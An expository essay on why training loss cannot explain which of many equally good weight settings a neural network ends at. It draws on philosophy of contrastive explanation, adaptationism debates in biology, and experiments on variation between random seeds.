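# Why loss reduction cannot explain which of many equally good solutions training selects

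## What training does, and why many solutions fit the data equally well

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The function depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a set of examples, measures the error as a single number called the training loss, and changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss.

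Some of what a network learns can be explained by its effect on the loss. An image classifier, for example, contains units that respond to edges because edges help to tell the images apart. This kind of explanation works less well for large networks, which can usually reach the same training loss with many different settings of their weights. The resulting networks may work differently inside or respond differently to new inputs. Since the loss is the same for all of them, it cannot explain why training ended at one and not another. Theorists now study this selection as a subject in its own right. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) lists "optimization and selection" among the four questions that organize the field, and asks what preference the training algorithm imposes that nobody explicitly specified.

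### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network whose full list of weights is w produces the output f(w, x) on the input x. The training data are N pairs, each an input with its correct answer. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard setup, in which a cost measures how far each output is from the correct answer and is zero only when the two agree. The loss L(w) is the average cost over the N examples. For numerical answers, the cost is usually the squared difference, sometimes halved.

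The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope:

new w = old w − η × gradient of L at old w

The learning rate η is a positive number that sets the size of the steps. For example, a loss with two weights might be L = (w1 + w2 − 2)². Its slope with respect to each weight is 2(w1 + w2 − 2). At the starting point (0, 0) the loss is 4 and both slopes are −4, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.4, 0.4), where the loss is 1.44. Each further step closes 40% of the remaining distance between w1 + w2 and 2. A learning rate of 0.25 brings the sum to 2 in one step. Above 0.5, every step overshoots and leaves the sum farther from 2 than before, so the loss grows.

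Real training sets are too large to process in full at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random subset of the examples, called a mini-batch, and follows the slopes of the loss on that subset. The weights also usually start at random values. A generator produces the random numbers from a number that the programmer chooses, called the random seed. Changing only the seed gives the network different starting weights and a different order of examples, so it is the simplest way to rerun training and compare the results.

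### The zero-loss set

The two-weight loss is zero at every point on the line w1 + w2 = 2, including (1, 1), (2.5, −0.5) and (−40, 42). The loss always has the same slope in both weights, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. A run that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1), while a run that starts at (3, 0) follows the same rule to the same final loss but ends at (2.5, −0.5).

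The line of solutions in the toy case is an instance of a general result from Cooper (2018), *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. To fit one training example perfectly, the weights must satisfy one equation, f(w, x) = y. Each independent equation typically reduces the dimension of the set of solutions by one. With p weights and m independent conditions, the settings that fit everything, called the zero-loss set, have dimension p − m, which is 2 − 1 = 1 in the toy case. If the network has several outputs, each output on each example counts as a condition, as Chemnitz and colleagues state in their version of the theorem. A network with a million weights and ten outputs, fitted to 10,000 images, must satisfy 100,000 conditions, so its zero-loss set has 900,000 dimensions. Cooper also showed that at a zero-loss minimum the loss curves upward in exactly m directions and has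 zero curvature in the other p − m.

The theorem holds "generically", meaning that it may require an arbitrarily small change to the data. Suppose the network computes w1 × w2 on its only example. If the right answer is 1, the zero-loss set is the smooth curve w1w2 = 1. If the right answer is 0, the set is the two coordinate axes, which is not a smooth curve because the axes cross at the origin. Changing the answer from 0 to a millionth removes the crossing.

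The count does not rule out an empty set. Cooper ruled it out for wide networks by constructing weights that fit any data set with distinct inputs, given a suitable activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its summed input) and at least as many units in the last hidden layer as there are examples. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), adds that perfect fits are expected to exist in much narrower networks too. When the conditions outnumber the weights, a perfect fit generically does not exist, so the count gives no family of solutions.

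### Symmetries of the weights

Minima come in multiples because different weights can define exactly the same function. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies the activation function and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. If two units in a layer swap places along with all their weights, the network's output stays the same. Ten units have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. If the activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve for which tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the sign of everything that enters a unit and everything that leaves it also keeps the output the same, because the two reversals cancel. Ten units allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of reversal, so a layer of ten units has about 3.7 billion equivalent settings in total. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) extends the count to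 deeper networks by multiplying over the layers, and gives a count of 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ for a single layer of 128 tanh units.

With other activation functions, the equivalent settings form a continuum. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. Each unit therefore adds one dimension to the set of equivalent settings. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add far more. Their attention heads are the components that relate one position in a text to others. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that two of the weight matrices in a head affect its output only through their product, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the function unchanged. For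 a head of 64 dimensions, this alone gives a 4,096-dimensional family of equivalent settings.

Spare units add still more freedom. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) considers a ReLU network that learns to match a target network. When both networks have n units, there are n! isolated global minima. If the learner has even one more unit, there are infinitely many, in a continuous family. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves a similar result for smooth activation functions, with infinitely many training points spread over the whole input space. In Cooper's count, each new independent example lowers p − m by one, so enough data would use up that freedom, but no amount of data removes the freedom that comes from symmetry and spare units.

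### Three senses of "equally good"

Two different networks can have the same loss, (w1 + w2 − 2)². The first has one input and computes (w1 + w2)x, and its only training example maps the input 1 to 2. Every point on the zero-loss line computes the same function, 2x, so where training stops on the line doesn't affect any output. The second network has two inputs and computes w1x1 + w2x2, and its only training example maps the input (1, 1) to 2. On the new input (1, 0), the weights (1, 1) give 1 and the weights (2.5, −0.5) give 2.5. Where training stops on the line changes this network's output for nearly every new input.

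"Equally good" can mean that two settings of the weights compute the same function, or only that they give the same outputs on the training data. Zhao and colleagues distinguish changes to the weights that preserve the output on all possible inputs from changes that preserve it only on a particular batch of data. They also define changes that preserve only the average loss over a distribution of data, and note that networks related by such a change should perform alike on that distribution but not necessarily on others.

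Two networks can also behave alike but use different internal mechanisms. For example, a chain of two weights that computes w2 × w1 × x has the same input-output function with (w1, w2) set to (10, 0.1) or (0.1, 10), because w1w2 = 1 in both cases. But an error of 0.01 in the value between the weights shifts the output by 0.001 in the first network and by 0.1 in the second. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which have no activation function, and finds that solutions with the same input-output map differ in their internal representations and sensitivity to noise. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a starker example by comparing a network of four noisy units with feedback among them to a chain in which signals run only forward. The two have identical input-output laws at their response delay, so an observer cannot distinguish them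 by their behavior there. Recording from one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Referring to "the" mechanism of a network can be misleading, because the same weights can support several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied a small network that computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Within one fixed set of weights, it found many subnetworks that each computed the whole function, and several valid interpretations of each subnetwork. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally distinct circuits with identical functions in language models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Different circuit diagrams are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms, unless researchers have first set a standard for telling mechanisms apart.

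Only some of these differences make selection worth explaining. Reordered units do not, because it makes no difference which of the 3.7 billion copies a run lands on, and the seed is enough to explain the outcome. Rescaled ReLU units are a borderline case, since the function stays the same but the loss around the solution becomes steeper or flatter, which can affect whether gradient descent can stay there. Differences on new inputs matter most, because people train networks to use them on new inputs. How much real networks differ in this way is a question for experiments. Differences in mechanism matter where noise, further training or an unfamiliar input would reveal them, and they also matter to anyone who wants to understand the network.

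### Adaptationist explanation

Evolutionary biologists have argued over a very similar form of explanation. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, attacked the "adaptationist programme", the habit of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each as the best available design for some function. They compared such traits to the spandrels of St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces left when a dome rests on rounded arches. The spaces are a by-product of the arches, though the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made to hold them. Gould and Lewontin concluded that a feature's origin often can't be inferred from its current use. Their example of *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail, is the closest to the case of training. On windy, rocky coasts the snail almost always has a white, thick,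 squat shell, and they were content to credit selection for that. But there are at least two developmental routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. They attributed the differences between islands to history, since the first steps happened to go one way on each island and others would have worked as well.

Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, treats their argument as a caution rather than an objection. He argues that calling a system optimal can be good science if the claim defines the quantity being optimized, identifies what limits it, and is supported by a calculation. He adds that maximizing a quantity predicts little if random mechanisms already score well on it. In a neural network, random weights fit the data badly, so a low loss rules out almost every setting of the weights, but it does not predict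 which of the remaining settings training selects.

An adaptationist explanation of a trained network accounts for a learned feature by its contribution to lowering the training loss, as a biologist might account for a trait by its contribution to fitness. Naomi Saphra drew the comparison in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), warning that features of a finished network may be leftovers or side effects of training, while granting that SGD is not literally evolution. An engineer writes the loss and can compute it at any time, whereas biologists have to estimate fitness, which depends on a changing environment. Gradient descent also chooses each step to lower the loss, while mutations occur without regard to their effect on fitness. This last difference is smaller than it looks, because Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient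 descent* (2020) that a network's weights follow gradient descent plus random noise if one makes small random changes to them, always keeps those that do not raise the loss, and keeps the others with a probability that falls as the rise in loss grows. But their proof concerns a single network, with no population, and they say that it does not extend to more elaborate evolutionary schemes. The parallel therefore supports Gould and Lewontin's form of argument but does not justify applying any particular evolutionary mechanism to training, especially one that depends on populations.

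The snail's shell and the trained network both leave open a contrastive question, about why one thing happened rather than another. If other networks would have fitted the data equally well but treated new inputs differently or worked differently inside, why did training produce this one, and what would a good answer have to contain?

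## The argument that loss cannot explain a choice between equals

The question "why this rather than that?" often needs a different answer from a plain "why this?". Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, uses Alan Garfinkel's 1981 example of the bank robber Willie Sutton to show that "why did Sutton rob banks?" can be several different questions. If the alternative is robbing candy stores, the answer may be that banks hold more money. If it is robbing bars, the answer may be that bar owners keep weapons at hand and bank tellers do not. Philosophers call the alternative that did not happen the foil. Which cause explains Sutton's choice depends on the foil, even though he did the same thing in both cases.

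*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) divides a why-question into three parts: the fact to explain (the topic), the set of alternatives (the contrast-class), and the sort of reason that counts as an answer (the relevance relation). Adam ate the apple rather than the pear because Eve offered him an apple, but explaining why he ate it rather than refusing it would require looking at his motives. The relevance relation determines whether someone who asks why blood circulates should be told "because the heart pumps it" or "to bring oxygen to the tissues", since each is a good answer to a different request.

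### What a contrastive answer must cite

Peter Lipton proposed a rule for such answers, the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) traces this wording to a 1990 article of his. In his standard example, which he works through in detail in *Making a Difference*, Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis but does not explain why Smith fell ill and Jones did not. Similarly, an invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not also invite him. By the same rule, if two solutions have the same training loss, that loss cannot explain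 why training selected one rather than the other.

Sober thinks the difference condition is too narrow. When a coin heavily biased toward heads lands heads, the bias explains why it did not land tails, although there was only one toss and so no second history to compare. A common cause of this kind can answer a contrastive question if it makes the actual outcome more probable than the foil. A fair coin fails this test, and so does a coin biased toward tails that lands heads.

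Sober's correction matters for neural networks because a training procedure may favor one kind of solution in every run. Read strictly, the difference condition would rule out this bias as an explanation, since the bias is present whichever solution results. The argument about loss therefore needs the broader requirement that a contrastive answer cite something that favors P over Q, either a difference between two histories or a common cause that makes P more probable.

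An explanation can favor P without making P likely. In one of van Fraassen's examples, ten outcomes start with a probability of 0.099 each. Once the explanation is known, one of them has a probability of 0.090 and the others have fallen below 0.001. That outcome is slightly less probable than before, but it is now far more probable than the alternatives. A large network can end training at so many different settings that each is extremely improbable, so if an explanation had to make its outcome likely, almost nothing about training could be explained.

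### The argument

With this requirement in place, the case against explaining selection by the loss has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite something that favors P over Q.
2. Training could have reached either of two solutions, P and Q, which have the same training loss but differ in some feature.
3. An adaptationist explanation of that feature cites only its contribution to lowering the training loss.
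4. A training loss that is the same at P and Q favors neither.
5. Therefore the adaptationist explanation does not answer why training produced P, which has the feature, rather than Q, which lacks it.

The feature can be useful even if the conclusion holds. Researchers often test a part of a network by removing it and measuring how much the loss rises, and in P the rise may be large. But that experiment compares P with a damaged copy of P. The argument compares P with Q, an intact network in which something else serves the same function, much as *Cerion* snails have more than one way to grow a thick shell.

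The loss does explain why training ended in the low-loss set rather than outside it. In the two-weight example, where L = (w1 + w2 − 2)², the loss at (3, 3) is 16 and both slopes are 8, so gradient descent would have moved on from there. At (1, 1), the loss and both slopes are zero, so it stops. This explains why training ended at (1, 1) rather than (3, 3), but not why it ended at (1, 1) rather than (2.5, −0.5), where the loss is also zero.

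### Following the two weights

In the two-weight example, the starting point decides between the equals, because the gradient always points along the direction (1, 1) or directly against it. With a learning rate η, each step changes the sum and the difference of the weights as follows:

new (w1 + w2 − 2) = (1 − 4η) × old (w1 + w2 − 2)

new (w1 − w2) = old (w1 − w2)

For any η between 0 and 0.5, a run that starts at (a, b) therefore ends at

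(1 + (a − b)/2, 1 − (a − b)/2).

Starting at (3, 0) leads to (2.5, −0.5), and starting at (0, 3) leads to (−0.5, 2.5). Both runs begin with a loss of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, both then have losses of 0.36, 0.13, 0.047 and so on, because the loss depends only on the sum of the weights, which is the same in both runs at every step. The two runs therefore have identical loss curves. But the network computes w1x1 + w2x2, so on the new input (1, 0) it outputs 2.5 after the first run and −0.5 after the second, and nobody could tell from even a complete record of the losses which run gave which answer.

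The starting weights meet Lipton's condition, because w1 − w2 was 3 in one run and −3 in the other, and everything else was the same. Lipton remarks that we compare Smith with Jones because nobody can compare Smith with the same Smith without paresis. In training, a researcher can come close to that ideal comparison by repeating a run with the same data and learning rate and changing only the starting weights.

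Someone who asks why the network answers 2.5 might also accept "because its first weight is 2.5". That reply uses a different relevance relation, under which an answer describes the mechanism of the finished network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask why a network generalizes in one specific way, and they look for the answer in its internal computations. Such an answer can be complete without explaining why training produced a network with those computations.

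### Loss value, loss surface and descent

Gradient descent takes the slope at every step from the loss function, so one could object that the loss does explain the endpoint. In this objection, "loss" could mean three things. The loss value is the number that a given setting of the weights receives. The loss surface is the way that number changes as the weights change, including its slopes and curvature. The process of descent is everything that turns slopes into a path: the starting weights, the learning rate, the order of the examples and the update rule.

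The shape of the loss surface can affect which solution training selects, even when every function keeps the same loss. Suppose a programmer writes the first weight as 2u, so that the network computes 2u·x1 + w2x2. The network can still represent the same functions, each with the same loss as before. But a change in u now has twice the effect of a change in w2, so the loss is steeper in u. From (0, 0), where the slopes are −8 and −4, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 leads to u = 0.8 and w2 = 0.4. The loss there is zero, so training stops. This network has learned 1.6x1 + 0.4x2, while the original learned x1 + x2.

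The training process also affects which solution the network reaches. If the update rule for the original network adjusts only w1 and leaves w2 at zero, training from the same starting point on the same loss surface ends at (2, 0). All four runs below fit the training example perfectly.

| Run | Function learned | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, start at (0, 0) | x1 + x2 | 1 |
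| Different start, (3, 0) | 2.5x1 − 0.5x2 | 2.5 |
| Different surface, first weight written as 2u | 1.6x1 + 0.4x2 | 1.6 |
| Different process, only w1 adjusted | 2x1 | 2 |

So the objection is right that the loss function helps to explain where training ends, since the path of training depends on the shape of the loss surface as well as on the starting point and the update rule. On this explanation, the network has a feature because the path happened to lead to a solution with that feature, and another path would have led to an equally good solution without it. The explanation is not adaptationist, because it does not attribute the feature to an improvement in fit.

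### Objectives that break the tie

The premise that P and Q are equally good is open to challenge as well. Engineers often add to the training loss a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, and gradient descent then lowers the sum of the two. For the two-weight network, this full objective is

(w1 + w2 − 2)² + λ(w1² + w2²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the objective is 0.2 at (1, 1) and 0.65 at (2.5, −0.5), so they are no longer equals. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step now also shrinks the difference between the weights by 2%, which halves it about every 34 steps. Given enough time, every run ends with both weights at about 0.95, wherever it started. In this case the objective does explain why training ended near (1, 1) rather than near (2.5, −0.5), and the starting point doesn't.

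That concession is limited, because weight decay breaks only some ties. Suppose that the network multiplies each input by two weights in turn, so that it computes u1v1x1 + u2v2x2, and that the training example is still (1, 1) with the answer 2. For a positive product p, the squares of the two weights have the smallest sum, 2p, when both weights are √p. If neither product is negative, the smallest possible penalty therefore depends only on the sum of the products, not on how that sum is divided between the inputs. With λ = 0.1, the best sum is 1.9. If the two weights in each pair are equal, a network that computes 1.9x1 and one that computes 0.95x1 + 0.95x2 both have a training loss of 0.01, squared weights that add up to 3.8, and a full objective of 0.39. No other setting of the weights does better. For the input (1, 0), however, the first network outputs 1.9 and the second outputs 0.95.

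The same argument applies to these two networks if "full objective" replaces "training loss" throughout. Adding more terms would raise the same problem for any solutions that tied on the new objective. The problem would disappear only if the objective had a single best solution and training reliably reached it. A preference that nobody wrote down might still act as a hidden penalty, and that possibility needs to be examined separately. Near-ties do too, because two solutions in a real network will seldom have exactly the same loss, and a small difference may or may not be enough to steer training.

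### Loss on future data

Solutions with the same training loss can have very different losses on later data. If the correct answer for the input (1, 0) turns out to be 1, the weights (1, 1) have no error on it and the weights (2.5, −0.5) have a squared error of 2.25. Better generalization cannot explain why training produced the weights (1, 1), because the run used only the example with input (1, 1). Had the correct answer for (1, 0) been 2.5, every slope and step would have been the same, and the run would have ended at the same weights, which would then have had the larger error. The outcome of training and good performance on new data may well share a cause. For instance, if the procedure is biased toward simple functions and the right answers also follow a simple rule, that bias explains why training selected a solution that generalizes well.

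Future data can affect the outcome by becoming training data. If the example for (1, 0) joins the training set, the slopes change and (2.5, −0.5) stops being a solution. Engineers also use examples held out of training to choose among finished networks. An engineer who trains 20 networks and keeps the one with the lowest held-out loss can explain why that network is in use rather than one of the other 19, but not why the run that produced it ended where it did.

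### Natural selection and individual traits

Biologists and philosophers have disputed a very similar point. The philosopher Casey Helgeson traces the dispute to *The Nature of Selection* (1984), in which Sober concluded that natural selection does not explain why any individual organism has the traits it has. Sober held that selection explains why a population contains organisms of one kind rather than others. He compared it to a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, one of the children in the room, can.

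Karen Neander objected that the comparison treats selection as a mere sieve. She argued that selection is cumulative, with each round working on what survived the last, so it helps build complex traits and thereby helps explain why an individual has them. Helgeson regards the disagreement as conceptual rather than empirical. He argues that either answer to Sober's question depends on a theory of whether an individual with other traits would still have been the same individual.

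The engineer who keeps one network out of 20 is selecting as in Sober's classroom example. Gradient descent is much closer to Neander's picture, since it works on one network and each step starts from the result of the last. The puzzle about identity is also less pressing, because the same network can clearly have different weights at different times. So it is reasonable to grant that the loss explains why this particular network fits its data. But accumulating steps does not explain a choice between equally good solutions. In the two-weight descent, every step moves the sum of the weights toward 2 and leaves their difference unchanged, so even a thousand steps favor neither (1, 1) nor (2.5, −0.5).

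### Explanation without a contrast

A defender of the adaptationist explanation could deny that an explanation needs a contrast. Sober himself does not assume that all explanations are contrastive, and he accepts that a cause can explain an outcome it made improbable. If each parent carries one copy of gene variant A and one of B, that explains why their child has two copies of A, although the chance was only one in four. Similarly, describing the process by which the loss led a run to (2.5, −0.5) might explain why the run ended there.

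This is consistent with the argument, whose conclusion concerns only the contrast with Q. Sober borrows an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn of 20% green balls and 80% red ones, and the ball is green. The contents of the urn explain why the ball is green, and why it is green rather than purple, but not why it is green rather than red. Similarly, the loss can explain why training ended at a member of the zero-loss set, and why it did not end outside the set, without explaining why it ended at this member rather than another.

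The defender cannot explain why the run ended at P rather than at another solution just by explaining why it ended at P and adding that a run cannot end in two places. Lipton calls this the exclusion model and rejects it because any explanation of an outcome would then explain equally well why that outcome occurred rather than any incompatible alternative. The high altitude of a race may explain why Johnson beat Christie, if Johnson runs well at altitude and Christie does not, but it does not explain why he beat Williams, who also runs well there.

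### Which kind of adaptationism fails

Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three views that go by the name "adaptationism", and the argument does not affect them equally. Empirical adaptationism is the view that natural selection is so powerful, and variation so unconstrained, that one can largely predict and explain the results of evolution from selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the apparent design of organisms is the great question of biology and that selection is the answer. Methodological adaptationism is the advice to approach organisms by looking for adaptation and good design. Godfrey-Smith stresses that none of these views implies another, so the argument has to be assessed against each one separately.

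Explanatory adaptationism about neural networks would hold that the remarkable fact about them is that they perform their tasks at all, and that lowering the loss explains this. This view is compatible with the argument. Someone who studies training can treat the choice between equally good solutions as unimportant, just as a biologist can say that selection explains perhaps 1% of genetic change at the molecular level and that this 1% is what matters. Godfrey-Smith cautions that ranking questions by importance may reflect the interests of those asking more than anything in nature. People who have to rely on a network's answers to unfamiliar inputs will care a great deal about which of the equally good solutions training produced.

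The methodological advice also still holds, but it can miss the influence of the starting weights. Godfrey-Smith reports one defense of the advice, that assuming optimality helps uncover other factors because a departure from the optimum is a sign that something besides selection was at work. Solutions with equal loss give no such sign, because they are all equally good. A researcher who studies one network and finds that each part helps lower the loss therefore has no reason to suspect that the starting weights mattered, and would need a second run to discover it.

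The argument contradicts at least the strong form of empirical adaptationism. Godfrey-Smith describes a test, due to Steven Orzack and Sober, that compares a model containing only selection with a fuller model that includes other evolutionary forces. If the simpler model predicts a trait about as well as the fuller one, adaptationism is right about that trait. In the two-weight example without a penalty, a model containing only the loss value predicts the final sum of the weights exactly but does not constrain their difference. A model that also contains the starting weights and the update rule predicts both. A weaker claim, that the loss determines nearly everything people care about in real networks, could still be true if the solutions that training reaches hardly differ in behavior. Whether they do is an empirical question, and answering it requires training the same network many times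 and comparing the results.

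## Whether equally good solutions really differ

Training runs that do about equally well on familiar data can still differ on out-of-distribution inputs, which are kinds of input absent from the training data.

### Two rules for parentheses

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Wattenberg and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

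| String | Equal counts | Properly nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | yes | yes | training, labeled true |
| `(()(` | no | no | training, labeled false |
| `())(` | yes | no | test of unfamiliar strings only |

The training set held 200,000 distinct strings of up to 40 parentheses, each shown five times. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three weight decay strengths, including zero. Li and colleagues trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, once for each pairing of five sets of starting weights with three orders of the examples. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in the training set. Li and colleagues then tested each network on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting, for which the counting rule always gives "true" and the nesting rule always gives "false".

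On these disputed strings, 66 networks output "true" every time, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 output "false" at least 90% of the time, close to what the nesting rule requires, but only three of them did so every time. About a dozen followed a cruder rule and output "true" whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, and it would have failed on half of the training strings whose correct answer was "false". Li and colleagues conclude that networks cluster around distinct rules instead of spreading along a continuum. The clusters are visible but loose, since more than half of the networks matched none of the three rules this closely.

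Depth had a large effect on which solution a network learned. Of the 66 perfect counters, 61 had one layer and five had three. No one-layer network learned nesting, two-layer networks tended toward it, and three-layer networks varied widely. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

Weight decay mattered too, but its effect depended on depth. It made counting more common among networks with one or three layers and nesting more common among those with two. Every one-layer network trained with any weight decay learned to count, while every two-layer network trained at the strongest setting learned to nest. So we can't use the idea that weight decay favors the simpler rule to predict what a network will learn unless we know which rule is simpler for a network of that depth.

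The comparison across seeds is the most relevant to which of several equally good solutions training selects, because a new seed changes neither the loss surface nor the objective. Adding a layer changes the loss surface, and weight decay changes the objective. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the examples, often moved accuracy on the disputed strings by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90. The two sources of randomness had about the same effect.

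Networks that follow the same rule can also differ internally. Some of the deeper networks contained attention heads that distinguished positions where closings outnumbered openings, and these networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues replaced all attention with uniform attention, which removes whatever the heads had picked out. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.5% on average. On the disputed strings, networks with one type of head became worse at nesting, while networks with another type became better. Heads of the second type accompany the nesting rule but interfere with it, and Li and colleagues suggest that they may be by-products, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. Tests on familiar strings alone would have shown almost no effect from either type.

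The experiment's one weakness as a test of the argument is that it matches the networks on accuracy rather than loss. Loss depends on how much probability a network gives to the right answer, so two networks that are both 99% accurate can have different losses.

### Larger networks

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had found similar splits in larger networks several years earlier. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they took BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and trained 100 copies further (fine-tuned them) to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on sentence pairs like those used in training. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer"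 and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

On the same test, the runs' results were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of examples. When given passive sentences such as "the senators were helped by the managers" and asked whether the senators helped the managers, no run got more than 4% right. Different runs can therefore behave alike even on unfamiliar inputs, because they can all make the same mistake.

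D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. This is a stricter condition than equal training loss, because the predictors must also perform about equally well on new examples.

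D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 give growth of 0.2 per day, but infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and about 30% in the second. They fitted the model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D, much as the starting weights determine where a run ends on the line w1 + w2 = 2.

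They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the copies. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated photographs but only 0.3 on photographs with altered brightness, so how much the copies differ depends heavily on which kind of unfamiliar image they are tested on.

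Seeds still matter in recent systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with two billion weights on 460 hours of recorded speech, using six seeds. The runs' word error rates, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong, differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same collection, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The run with the lowest error on the original collection had the highest error on Common Voice. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed could affect them only through the order of the data and through dropout, which switches off random units during training. Most of the variation remained without dropout.

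More data can narrow such differences, though not reliably. Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequally each run treated groups of speakers. Changing the seed usually affected these gaps between groups more than a large change in the model's audio compression did when training used 460 hours of speech, but usually less when it used 960 hours, which also included more varied recordings. However, going from 100 hours to 460 increased the variation between seeds.

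*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports 278 runs of pretraining, the long first stage of training before fine-tuning, that differed only in their seeds. Among runs whose final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, generalization after fine-tuning varied 7.2-fold. Lower loss correlated with better generalization but accounted for only 17% of the variance. Two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss reached the top two tiers of generalization, where one or two would be expected by chance.

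Losses within a 5% band are nearly but not exactly equal, so the small differences between them could account for the 17%. The correlation does not show that they do, since whatever made a run generalize well may also have lowered its loss slightly. Either way, something else must explain the remaining 83%.

### Where runs agree

Some of the apparent variation between seeds comes from small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* makes this point with two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times on the same task.

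The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the 2023 paper's estimate is that this would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model the figures are 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from real differences between the runs. Sampling noise cannot account for the parentheses result either, because the noise from 1,000 test strings has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. Ginjala and colleagues checked for sampling noise directly by making their set of accented speech almost four times larger, and the variation between seeds barely changed.

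Larger language models can also agree closely on broad measures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks for three seeds of a model with three billion weights. The seeds differed by 1.6 points on a grammar test. But differences on individual cases can cancel out in an average, so similar averages are weak evidence that the models agree case by case.

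Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models one prediction at a time. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Fehlauer and colleagues measured how far these probabilities differed between five seeds of the same model, for models of 14 million to 410 million weights. They found four phases:

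1. For about 16 steps, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token.
2. Until about step 256, they become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. Until about step 2,000, they grow apart as they start to use context.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest end training about as far apart as they began.

The loss falls throughout, including the phase when the models grow apart, so runs can all improve while becoming more different in how they predict.

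An adaptationist can fairly attribute the late convergence to the falling loss. If two language models matched the true probabilities of text exactly, they would give identical predictions in every context that occurs in the data. The closer models get to that limit, the less their predictions can differ on familiar text.

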